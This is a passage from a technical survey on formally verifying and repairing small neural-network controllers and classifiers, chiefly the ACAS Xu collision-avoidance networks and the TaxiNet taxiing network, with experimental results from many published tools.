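| Distance (feet) | 36,000 to 60,760 | 12,000 to 62,000 | Over 55,947 |
| Angle to the intruder | At least 40° to the left | At least 40° to either side | Any |
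| Relative heading | Within 0.01 radians of −3.14 | Within 0.005 radians of −3.14 | Any |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 900 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 600 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |
| Known inputs in the region that fit the pattern | 195 of 195 | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
| Direct proof with Reluplex | 31 minutes | Timeout after 12 hours | About 5 hours |
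| Divided proof | 7 minutes | Longest job 2 hours 10 minutes | Longest job 1 hour 30 minutes |

For each property, they chose the pattern that covered the most known inputs in the region. This was the same layer-5 pattern every time.

Only property 1 follows the two-half rule. Its σ is the strengthened pattern from the previous section, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The pattern's own proof took 5 minutes, and Reluplex proved that A implies the pattern in another 2 minutes. Strengthening a pattern makes the second half easier to prove but the first half harder, because A must now imply all 48 conditions. Learning the patterns for every layer took another 4.5 minutes, so the total was still well below 31 minutes.

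For properties 2 and 3, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the known inputs in the region, so A could not imply it. Gopinath and colleagues covered these regions piece by piece:

1. They took the known inputs that fit the layer-5 pattern and recorded which neurons each one turned on, from the first layer to the fifth.
2. For each distinct record, Reluplex checked that every input in A with those neurons on and off gets "clear of conflict". These checks ran in parallel and took an hour for property 2 and under 6 minutes for property 3.
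3. They found a box of inputs inside each record's region, divided the rest of A into parts, and had Reluplex check these in parallel too.

In the small network, the pattern "N11 on, N12 off" covers 40% of the box A, including the smaller box 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.45, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ −0.45. The part of A outside this smaller box divides into two boxes, one with x1 from 0.45 to 1 and the other with x1 from 0.2 to 0.45 and x2 from −0.45 to 0. Bound propagation alone now gives lower limits of 0.025 and 0.01 for the sum entering N21, so the network predicts class 1 throughout both.

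This proof is valid, but it doesn't use σ as an intermediate step. Gopinath and colleagues note that the original layer-5 pattern implies the advisory only after strengthening, so they had to check each record against the advisory directly. The experiments therefore never reuse a proved second half, even though all three properties have the same required output and starting pattern.

### How much of the speedup comes from the cut?

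For properties 2 and 3, the comparison is between the running time of the longest of many parallel jobs and that of one direct run. Property 3 went from 5 hours to 1.5, a 3.3-fold speedup that the server's eight cores could achieve without any reduction in total work. The longest job's time also understates the total elapsed time if there were more jobs than cores, or if the two rounds of checks ran one after the other.

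Input splitting probably accounts for much of the gain. Most of the boxes that Gopinath and colleagues list for proved activation patterns have no volume. Removing boxes like these leaves nearly all of A to check, but in smaller pieces. Split-and-Conquer divides ACAS Xu queries by input range without needing patterns. In a fairer baseline, the direct proof would have used the same eight cores and split the inputs too.

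Property 1 avoids this problem, but it is only one result on one network. Reluplex was also no longer the fastest option when the work appeared in 2019. Property 2 is the same as φ6 from the Reluplex benchmark, on the same network, and ReluVal had already proved φ6 directly in under a minute. Gopinath and colleagues describe the two-half rule again in their 2025 paper on Prophecy, using Marabou as the solver, but they report no new times for ACAS Xu. Dividing the proof no longer has an obvious benefit for networks of this size.

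### Networks that do not fit in memory

Splitting a large network can also reduce the memory needed to verify it. Modern verifiers keep bounds for the whole network in GPU memory, and a deep network can exhaust that memory before the search begins. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CoVeNN, which divides a network into up to three parts and gives each one to an existing verifier.

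CoVeNN uses a range for each neuron at the cut instead of an on/off pattern. Bound propagation gives the initial ranges, which are usually too wide. CoVeNN then searches for inputs that push the neurons as high and as low as possible, and picks candidate ranges between these observed values and the initial limits. The verifier tries to prove the candidate ranges. If it cannot, CoVeNN widens them to whatever the verifier did prove, and uses those ranges to try to verify the next part of the network.

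Duong and colleagues tested this on 140 robustness queries about seven image networks, using a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory:

| Tool | Properties proved (of 140) |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, first ranges only | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties on the largest network, which has 110 layers. A separate test on networks of increasing depth suggests that CoVeNN's advantage comes from saving memory. On the three shallowest networks, which fit in memory, NeuralSAT proved 20 of 30 properties with or without CoVeNN. On the three deepest, NeuralSAT ran out of memory every time without CoVeNN and proved 21 of 30 properties with it.

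Separate ranges also lose information about how neurons vary together. In the small network, the tightest possible ranges after the first layer are 0.2 to 2 for N11 and 0 to 1 for N12. These ranges allow N11 = 0.2 together with N12 = 1, a combination that makes the classes tie but that no input in A produces. If CoVeNN cut the network there, it would return "unknown" however much it refined the ranges. It also never reports a counterexample, because a combination of values that violates the property at the cut may not correspond to any real input.

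*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) also splits the network at a hidden layer, because the special hardware it uses can handle only a limited number of binary variables. Bound propagation computes a box that contains the possible outputs of the first part, and the hardware works only on the second part.

### Replacing the first half with a monitor

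For a camera network, the first half can be impossible even to state, because nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved only the second half for an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and direction. They recorded the range of each neuron's values in a late layer over the training images and assumed that new images would produce values within these ranges. While the car drives, a monitor raises a warning if a value falls outside its range.

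To represent the road condition, the researchers trained a small second network to recognise right-hand bends from the same late layer. The solver then searched the recorded ranges for values that this network classifies as a right-hand bend but that make the main network steer the wrong way. It proved that the main network never suggests steering far left in such a bend, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight on. Both the monitor and the bend detector limit the guarantee. The proof does not cover any right-hand bends that the detector misses.

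Cheng and colleagues also found separate ranges too loose, so they recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons as well. The same addition would fix the small example. N12 never exceeds N11 in A, so the sum entering N21 is at least 0.3·N11, and therefore at least 0.06.

### Reusing work between proofs

Reuse is most valuable when a verifier has to answer thousands of similar queries. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that stores a "template", a box of values at a hidden layer from which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. For each new query about the same image, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the verifier can stop there.

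Templates at earlier layers save more work per match, but Das and colleagues found that they usually match fewer queries. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take equally long to analyse. A template at layer 2 that matches 80% of queries avoids 57% of the work, while one at layer 5 that matches every query avoids only 29%.

They tested templates with 750,000 queries per network, based on changes to a few pixels in ten images. Templates at layers 2 and 3, the choice in earlier work, made the verifier up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but slowed it by as much as 14% on others. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, no query matched a template. A template must leave a neuron undecided if any matching query does. When different queries leave different neurons undecided, a template wide enough to match most of them becomes too loose to prove. Their tool, FastCert, tries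 200 sample queries first, then chooses which layers to use for templates or uses none. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as always using layers 2 and 3.

These tests used verifiers that only propagate bounds. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended Marabou, a complete solver, to store combinations of on and off neurons that it has ruled out. In box A, for example, no violation has N12 off. This remains true in any smaller box inside A, so Marabou can skip the case where N12 is off there. It may not hold in a larger box. If x1 can go down to −1, the classes tie at (−1, 0), where N12 is off.

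The method suits input splitting, because each part lies inside the region that was split. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, remembering these combinations cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. In a search for the largest safe change to each of 1,000 MNIST images, it cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number completed from 160 to 185. The third task was to find the smallest set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any combinations to reuse, and their average set shrank only from 849 pixels to 844.

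## Repairing a network with a constraint solver: NNrepair

When a verifier finds a counterexample, someone has to correct the network. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the φ8 violation in ACAS Xu, but retraining can change every weight and so introduce new errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, add that retraining a large network can take days or weeks, and that the original training data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of failed inputs, needs less data, but the network may forget what it learned before. Researchers call this forgetting "drawdown" and usually measure it as the fall in accuracy on inputs the repair was not meant to affect.

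The alternative is to change only a few weights. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) treats the changes as unknowns and uses the SMT solver Z3 to find them. The tool builds on NeuroSPF.

### From a suspect weight to a solver query

NNrepair edits one layer and handles one class at a time. It starts from failing examples, which belong to the class but which the network assigns to another, and passing examples, which the network classifies correctly.

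1. Find the suspect neurons. In the last layer, this is the output for the class.
2. Score each edge into a suspect neuron. The score is the average size of the value the edge carries on failing examples, minus the same average on passing examples.
3. Add an unknown change δ to the weights of the highest-scoring edges, and run the examples concolically. The values arriving from earlier layers are ordinary numbers, so each neuron's sum is linear in the δs.
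4. Have Z3 find small δs that correct the failing examples and keep the passing ones right.

Suppose the small example network should assign (1, 2) to class 1. It computes N21 = 0 and N22 = 0.3, which gives the outputs (−0.3, 0.3), so class 2 wins. The passing examples are (1, −1), in class 1, and (0, 1), in class 2. The edge from N22 to y1 carries 0.3 on the failing example and an average of 0.05 on the passing ones, so it scores 0.25. The edge from N21 to y1 scores −0.5. NNrepair would therefore try the edge from N22, whose weight becomes −1 + δ:

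- At (1, 2), class 1 wins only if 0.3·(−1 + δ) > 0.3, so δ must be above 2.
- At (0, 1), class 2 wins only if 0.1·(−1 + δ) < 0.1, so δ must be below 2.

The solver returns UNSAT. Changing any other weight in the last layer doesn't help either, because the second-layer values at (1, 2) are three times those at (0, 1), so the last layer gives both inputs the same class. The first-layer values are in the same proportion, so editing the second layer fails too.

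A change to the first layer does work. If the weight from x2 to N11 increases by an amount δ between 1.1 and 1.2, the network classifies all three examples correctly. With δ = 1.15, the outputs are (0.05, −0.05) at (1, 2) and (−0.025, 0.025) at (0, 1).

But this repair also switches (4, 3) from class 2 to class 1. In any square centred on (0, 0), it changes the answer for a third of the inputs, counting ties. The query allowed this because its constraints cover only three points. With (4, 3) added to the passing examples, no change to this weight satisfies all the constraints.

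### Rules in place of missing answers

Repairs to the last layer can target the right class directly, but the correct values for neurons in a hidden layer are unknown. Having a solver trace each change through to the output may produce too many constraints, so NNrepair takes the Prophecy rule with the most support for the class and requires the examples to fit its activation pattern. The suspect neurons are those whose on/off state on a failing example differs from the one in the rule. An example that fits the rule will probably get the right class, but this is certain only if a solver has proved the rule.

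In the small network, the second-layer rule for class 1 is "N21 on, N22 off", and (1, 2) puts both neurons in the wrong state. Changing the N12-to-N21 weight from −0.2 to 0.1 and the N12-to-N22 weight from 0.1 to 0 corrects both. The passing example (1, −1) is unaffected because N12 is off there. However, (0, 1) now goes to class 1. The constraints don't prevent this because, for a hidden layer, they cover only examples of the class being repaired.

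Usman and colleagues therefore call the result an expert for one class, and use its answer only when it assigns an input to that class. MNIST needs ten experts. If exactly one expert assigns an image to its own class, that class is the answer. If none does, NNrepair uses the original network's answer. If several do, it can use the original network's answer, choose the expert with the highest score, or take a vote among the other experts. It can also merge all the experts' changes into one network, averaging those in a hidden layer. An optional filter discards experts that do not improve on the original network's balance of precision and recall.

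### Three kinds of fault

Usman and colleagues tried to use NNrepair to improve accuracy on normal images, undo the effects of poisoned training data and resist adversarial images. In the poisoning test, an attacker had added training images with a white square in one corner and a false label, so the network classified any digit with the square as 7 and any CIFAR-10 picture with it as a horse. The table gives changes in test accuracy in percentage points, with the effect on normal images in brackets.

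| Test images | Hidden-layer repair | Last-layer repair |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network with 96.34% accuracy | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, network with 98.89% accuracy | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, network with 81.04% accuracy | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| MNIST, poisoned | +1.81 (−0.01) | +45.56 (−3.11) |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | +0.81 (+0.02) | +3.77 (−0.61) |
| MNIST, adversarial | +3.87 (−4.15) | +10.40 (−3.14) |
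| CIFAR-10, adversarial | +0.34 (−0.07) | +0.27 (−0.27) |

Only the poisoned MNIST network improved greatly. Its accuracy on images with the square rose from 10.38% to 55.94%, while its accuracy on normal digits fell by about three points. Merging the experts or choosing the highest score produced the whole gain, while voting or deferring to the original network produced none.

Elsewhere the gains were small. An extra 0.02 points on MNIST means two more correct images in 10,000. MODE, a tool that retrains on selected data, changed the accuracy of the same two MNIST networks by +0.37 and −0.40 points. The figures in the table may be somewhat optimistic, because they show whichever combination method did best on the test images. Usman and colleagues advise users to choose the method using separate data.

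Z3 solved each expert's constraints within a minute, but generating the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes. In a timing test on MNIST, running a full set of hidden-layer experts made classification 7.8 times slower, while last-layer experts made it 4% slower. A merged network runs at the original speed.

Usman and colleagues state that NNrepair gives no formal guarantees. Even a correct solution for the last layer covers only the examples in the query, and merging experts can undo part of that repair.

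### The smallest change is not always harmless

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, looked for the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects its outputs on a list of inputs. They fixed the inputs, treated the weights of one layer as unknowns, and gave the resulting problem to a verifier as an ordinary query. They narrowed down the minimum by repeating the query with different limits on the size of the change.

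To make a network satisfy a property, rather than only correct its outputs on a list of inputs, they alternated between editing and verifying it. Each time the verifier found a new counterexample, they added it to the list and edited the network again. They tried this on the ACAS Xu network that violates φ8. The first two edits changed one weight each, and the third changed two. They stopped the verifier after several days, while it was still checking the third version.

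A small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In another experiment, Goldberger and colleagues altered an MNIST network's answers to 100 "watermarks", one at a time. These were secret images that the owner had trained the network to label oddly. When they minimised the largest change to any single weight, accuracy on normal digits fell from 97% to an average of 87%. Minimising the total change gave an average of 94%, but accuracy fell to 56% in the worst case.

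### Repairing every point in a region

Repair is hard partly because a ReLU network's weights determine both which neurons are on and what values those neurons pass on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two roles by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the repair changes only the second copy, which computes the values. The output is then linear in the changes to any one layer, so linear programming can find the smallest change to that layer that repairs the network, or prove that no such change exists.

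In the small network, this allows a repair that the ordinary form does not. Changing the x1-to-N12 weight from 1 to −3 in the value copy makes N12 compute −1 at (1, 2). N12 and N22 are still on in the original copy, so both pass on negative values, and the outputs are (0.1, −0.1). In an ordinary network, the ReLU would turn −1 into zero and the classes would tie. The answer at (0, 1) stays the same because x1 is zero there.

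Since the edit never moves the boundaries between linear pieces, it can also guarantee the output class across a whole region. If the network outputs class 1 at every corner of a piece, it outputs class 1 throughout the piece. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have the same activation pattern, and the repaired network outputs class 1 at both, so it also outputs class 1 at every point on the line segment between them.

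Finding all the linear pieces was practical only in one or two dimensions, but φ8 covers a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices through it. They proved the property on these slices, but the slices have no volume in five dimensions, and 290 of 5,466 counterexamples from other slices remained.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction with a tool called APRNN, described in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. APRNN keeps a single copy of the weights and can edit the weights and biases of several layers. The edits make the network linear on each region, so correct outputs at a region's corners again guarantee correct outputs inside it. The table compares repairs of the same ACAS Xu network.

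| Repair | What it covered | Time | Previously correct points broken | Other violations fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | Listed counterexamples to φ8 | Stopped after several days | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | φ8 on ten flat slices | 21 seconds | 0 of 5,466 | 94.7% |
| APRNN, local | Five properties in 24 small boxes | 56 seconds | 0.60% of 284 million | 100% |
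| APRNN, global | Five properties over their full input ranges | 102 seconds | Not reported | None left to fix |

The global repair is the strongest result, because it guarantees φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 for every input they cover. But these five properties are too weak to show that the repaired network is "provably safe", as Tao and colleagues call it. A network that always advised "weak left", and always gave clear of conflict a middling score below 1,500, would satisfy all five. Judging the repair requires knowing how often the new network still agrees with the old one or with the lookup table. Side effects are a real concern, because the local repair made about 1.7 million previously correct test points violate a property.

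Specifying regions by their corners also suits ACAS Xu better than images, because a box over its five inputs has only 32 corners, while a box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴. For MNIST, Tao and colleagues used regions with seven corners, each a rotated version of the same foggy digit.

### Patches and retraining

Some tools leave the original network unchanged and add a small patch that acts only near the faulty inputs. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents one such tool, PatchPro, and compares it with the two methods above. In one test on 50 adversarial images, all three tools fully corrected a small MNIST network. Accuracy on normal images fell by 30.9 points with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and 19.7 with APRNN, but did not fall with PatchPro. The paper also reports that on a convolutional network, accuracy fell by only 0.8 and 0.0 points with the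 older methods, so the loss depends heavily on the network.

REASSURE, the tool from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds a patch for each faulty linear piece, which can make a network much bigger. When Tao and colleagues used it to repair 500 pieces of an MNIST network, the network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify an image. The repair caused no drawdown (loss of existing accuracy), but it did not correct any similar images. Tao and colleagues also describe cases where REASSURE returns a wrong repair instead of reporting that the requirements conflict.

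Retraining can also come with a guarantee if a verifier checks the result. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly trains the network with a penalty for each known counterexample until a fast search finds no more. It then calls a verifier, and returns to training if the verifier finds a violation. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses retraining to repair violations of φ2 in 34 ACAS Xu networks, and measures side effects on more than 24 million points per network. φ2 is a convenient test because so many networks violate it, but Katz and colleagues had judged those violations acceptable, so removing them shows that a method works without necessarily making the networks safer.

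### Verifying the edited network

An edit can invalidate earlier proofs. The small network classified every point in the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −2 ≤ x2 ≤ −1 as class 1 before the first-layer repair, but the classes now tie at (0, −1). In the Reluplex example's box, 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0, class 1 is still the output throughout, but the lowest value of y1 falls from 0.06 to 0.025. The rule "N21 on implies class 1" does not have to be proved again, because it involves only the layers after the edit.

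Old proofs can speed up the new check. For the Reluplex box, the old certificate's multipliers still give a contradiction in both cases when applied to the edited equations. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that similarly uses the proof for the original network to verify an updated one.

Even re-verifying an edited ACAS Xu network from scratch is now quick. Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per query in the 2026 competition, so checking one network against all ten properties would take at most about 20 minutes. The check should use the final stored weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools usually search over continuous values and then round them, and rounding could bring a violation back.

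The same work explains why repair is generally harder than verification. A verifier looks for one bad input, while a repair tool must find a change for which no bad input exists. If the new weights must come from a finite list, the problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that contains NP and, most researchers believe, is larger than it. APRNN avoids this difficulty by considering only repairs it can express with linear constraints, so it may miss a repair that exists.

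Even a verified edit can change what happens later in a flight, because different advice leads the aircraft into different situations. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses this problem for other neural-network controllers with a tool called ReachECO. When a safety proof for the controlled system fails, ReachECO searches for new control decisions and checks their consequences over a limited number of steps. These checks require a lot of computation over long periods, and a controller that was unsafe to begin with may need many patches.

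## Does a verified network prevent collisions? ACAS Xu in closed loop

Property φ3 from the Reluplex benchmark requires a network never to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. It constrains one advisory from one network, but during an encounter the system issues a new advisory every second. The ownship turns in response, which changes the distance and angles on which the next advisory depends. The previous advisory also determines which network runs next. An encounter between two aircraft at the same altitude can use five networks. The choice of network also depends on the time to loss of vertical separation, which can bring in the other 40.

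Each output can look reasonable while the sequence leads to a collision. For example, the networks might alternate between left and right, so the ownship hardly leaves its original course. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore call the Reluplex properties "only sanity checks". To rule out a collision, a verifier must analyse the closed loop, which consists of the networks and the motion of both aircraft. The analysis usually checks for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

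### Following an encounter forward

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the possible situations into small boxes, called cells, and work forward in time:

1. Start with every cell in which an encounter could begin.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in it.
3. For each of these advisories, compute where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable, and repeat from there.

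If the set of reachable cells stops changing and never includes a collision, the system is safe for all future time.

Suppose an intruder flies level, 100 to 110 feet above an ownship that is climbing at 0 to 1 foot per second. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. If h is the height difference and v the climb rate, then one second later

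h′ = h − v + 6.1 and v′ = v − 12.2.

The intruder is now 105.1 to 116.1 feet above. If the network could also advise a climb somewhere in the same cell, the method adds a second region, with the intruder 92.9 to 103.9 feet above.

The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible throughout it. A proof of safety is therefore sound, but a collision reported as reachable may be a false alarm.

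Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two simplified systems they built, inspired by ACAS X prototypes. One of them, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents, and the proof for an intruder in level flight took 5.5 processor-hours. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. It failed when the pilot reacted three seconds late, because the system could keep reversing its advice while the pilot followed an older advisory. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

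Verifying HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, took 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 processor-hours. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but only for an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder flying in a straight line at 185 feet per second. The proof failed when slightly different turn rates were allowed. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more often, and could then prove safety with a small tolerance in the turn rates. They could not prove safety for equal speeds or for position errors of up to 5%.

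Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They also assumed that the two aircraft fly at fixed speeds (700 and 600 feet per second) and the same altitude, and that the intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe from 90.3% of the starting states, with the other 9.7% undecided. The share proved safe was lowest, at about 75%, for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

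### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, aimed to cover the networks' full range of speeds. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship also flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". A real system would have to cope with much more, so it should at least be safe under these conditions.

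Their method starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets, each with a particular last advisory.
2. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. This step is exact, because flight at a fixed turn rate is a linear transformation of the aircraft's positions and velocities.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points. Keep only the states in which a network would have issued the required advisory, trying each of the five possible previous advisories.
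4. Repeat from the states that remain. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete path to a collision. If no states remain, nothing leads to that set of collisions.

The rounding, called quantisation, removes the need for a verifier. Every state in a grid cell gives the network the same input, so one run gives the output for the whole cell. However, a safety proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in this way. When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again.

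### The collisions

The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states. The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also failed. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters:

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but they still came within 309 feet |
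| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship turned into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship kept turning right until the two were 498.5 feet apart with no vertical separation |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying, because the system caused the danger. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the networks turned the ownship right by almost 90 degrees over 54 seconds, which brought the aircraft within 254 feet of each other.

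In the third encounter, ACAS Xu used ten of its 45 networks in 75 seconds. In the fourth, the switch happened when the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

None of the ten Reluplex properties applies at any moment of the first two encounters. φ3, for example, applies only when both aircraft are flying near their top speeds, but the ownship here was near its minimum speed. Networks could therefore satisfy all ten and still produce both collisions.

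Random simulation found such cases less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. None involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, simulation found only about one collision in every 14 batches.

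Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. But it checks for collisions only once per second of flight. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

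### Safety Nets: correcting every disagreement with the table

Another approach is to make the networks match the lookup table they replace. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) does this for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. A Safety Net combines neural networks with a table of corrections. After training, a program runs the networks on every grid point of the original table and stores the right advisory wherever a network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one, or the network's answer if there isn't.

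The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, however poor the networks are. A worse network only needs more corrections.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
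| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory, without a GPU | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need. This comparison is too generous because the two simplified systems have much smaller tables, and the Safety Nets produce only an advisory, not a score for each option. A list of the correct advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net. They estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the VerticalCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. It is still unknown whether the method saves memory on the real tables, which are much larger. By their estimate, each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

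HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the rounding determines the advisory. The first Safety Net, from 2021, had a stronger guarantee in this respect. According to Christensen and colleagues, its developers used verifiers to check 304,000 continuous boxes instead of single points, though only for one pair of speeds and with no vertical separation.

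Matching the table also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. The table can allow a small risk of collision to avoid needless alerts, so someone would still have to analyse it in closed loop. Bak and Tran's backward search could be adapted for this, because it already treats a network with rounded inputs as a large lookup table.

### Why open-loop proofs are still useful

For networks as small as these, developers can now check single answers quickly enough to repeat the checks after every change. The checks can expose a fault before anyone has built a model of the aircraft, as Reluplex did with φ8. Closed-loop analysis often relies on the same tools. Julian and Kochenderfer used ReluVal to find the possible advisories at each step, as did Clavière and colleagues.

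An open-loop proof can guarantee closed-loop safety if it establishes the right property. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a set of rules that defines which actions are allowed in each situation. For a car following another, the envelope always allows full braking, but allows gentler braking or acceleration only when the gap and speeds meet certain conditions. A separate proof shows that a controller that obeys the envelope never causes a crash, however long the journey. The verifier then only has to check that the network chooses an allowed action in every situation the proof covers.

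With this method, Teuber and colleagues proved that some vertical collision-avoidance scenarios stay safe indefinitely. In others, they found the regions where the network's advice was unsafe. The method requires an envelope already proved safe. The resulting properties also often contain products of variables, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. To check these properties, they built a tool that breaks them into simpler queries.

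Closed-loop results for the prototype networks, including the collisions that Bak and Tran found, do not show whether the standardised ACAS Xu is safe, because it uses tables instead. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the standardised logic also interpolates between grid points and averages the costs over the intruder's possible positions, given the sensor errors. It can then add further costs, for example to avoid advice that conflicts with the other aircraft's manoeuvre. The 2026 Safety Nets could not simply replace the tables, because these steps need a cost for every advisory and the Safety Nets return only the best advisory.

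## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: TaxiNet

TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system, receives a camera image, whereas the ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers that describe an encounter directly. The network uses the image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

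Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Researchers at Stanford use a much smaller version that takes greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. Its controller computes the steering angle as

φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ,

where p is the estimated cross-track error in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away, the controller steers 8.1 degrees back towards the centreline.

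Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The formal studies below check looser limits of 8 or 10 metres.

### Why limits on pixels are not enough

TaxiNet takes a camera image as input, not the aircraft's position. The condition "the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline" is as easy to write down as any ACAS Xu property, but to check it, a verifier needs the set of images that the camera could produce from that position. These images vary with sunlight, weather, skid marks and where the painted dashes fall in the picture. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues point out that someone would have to define, in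 terms of pixels, all images that look like a runway.

Local robustness queries, such as the taxiing queries in the Split-and-Conquer experiments, avoid this problem by checking a small box around one image. The box contains speckled images that no camera would produce, but it leaves out ordinary changes such as shadows. If each pixel can change by 5% of the brightness range, a shadow that darkens half the picture by 30% of that range is far outside the box.

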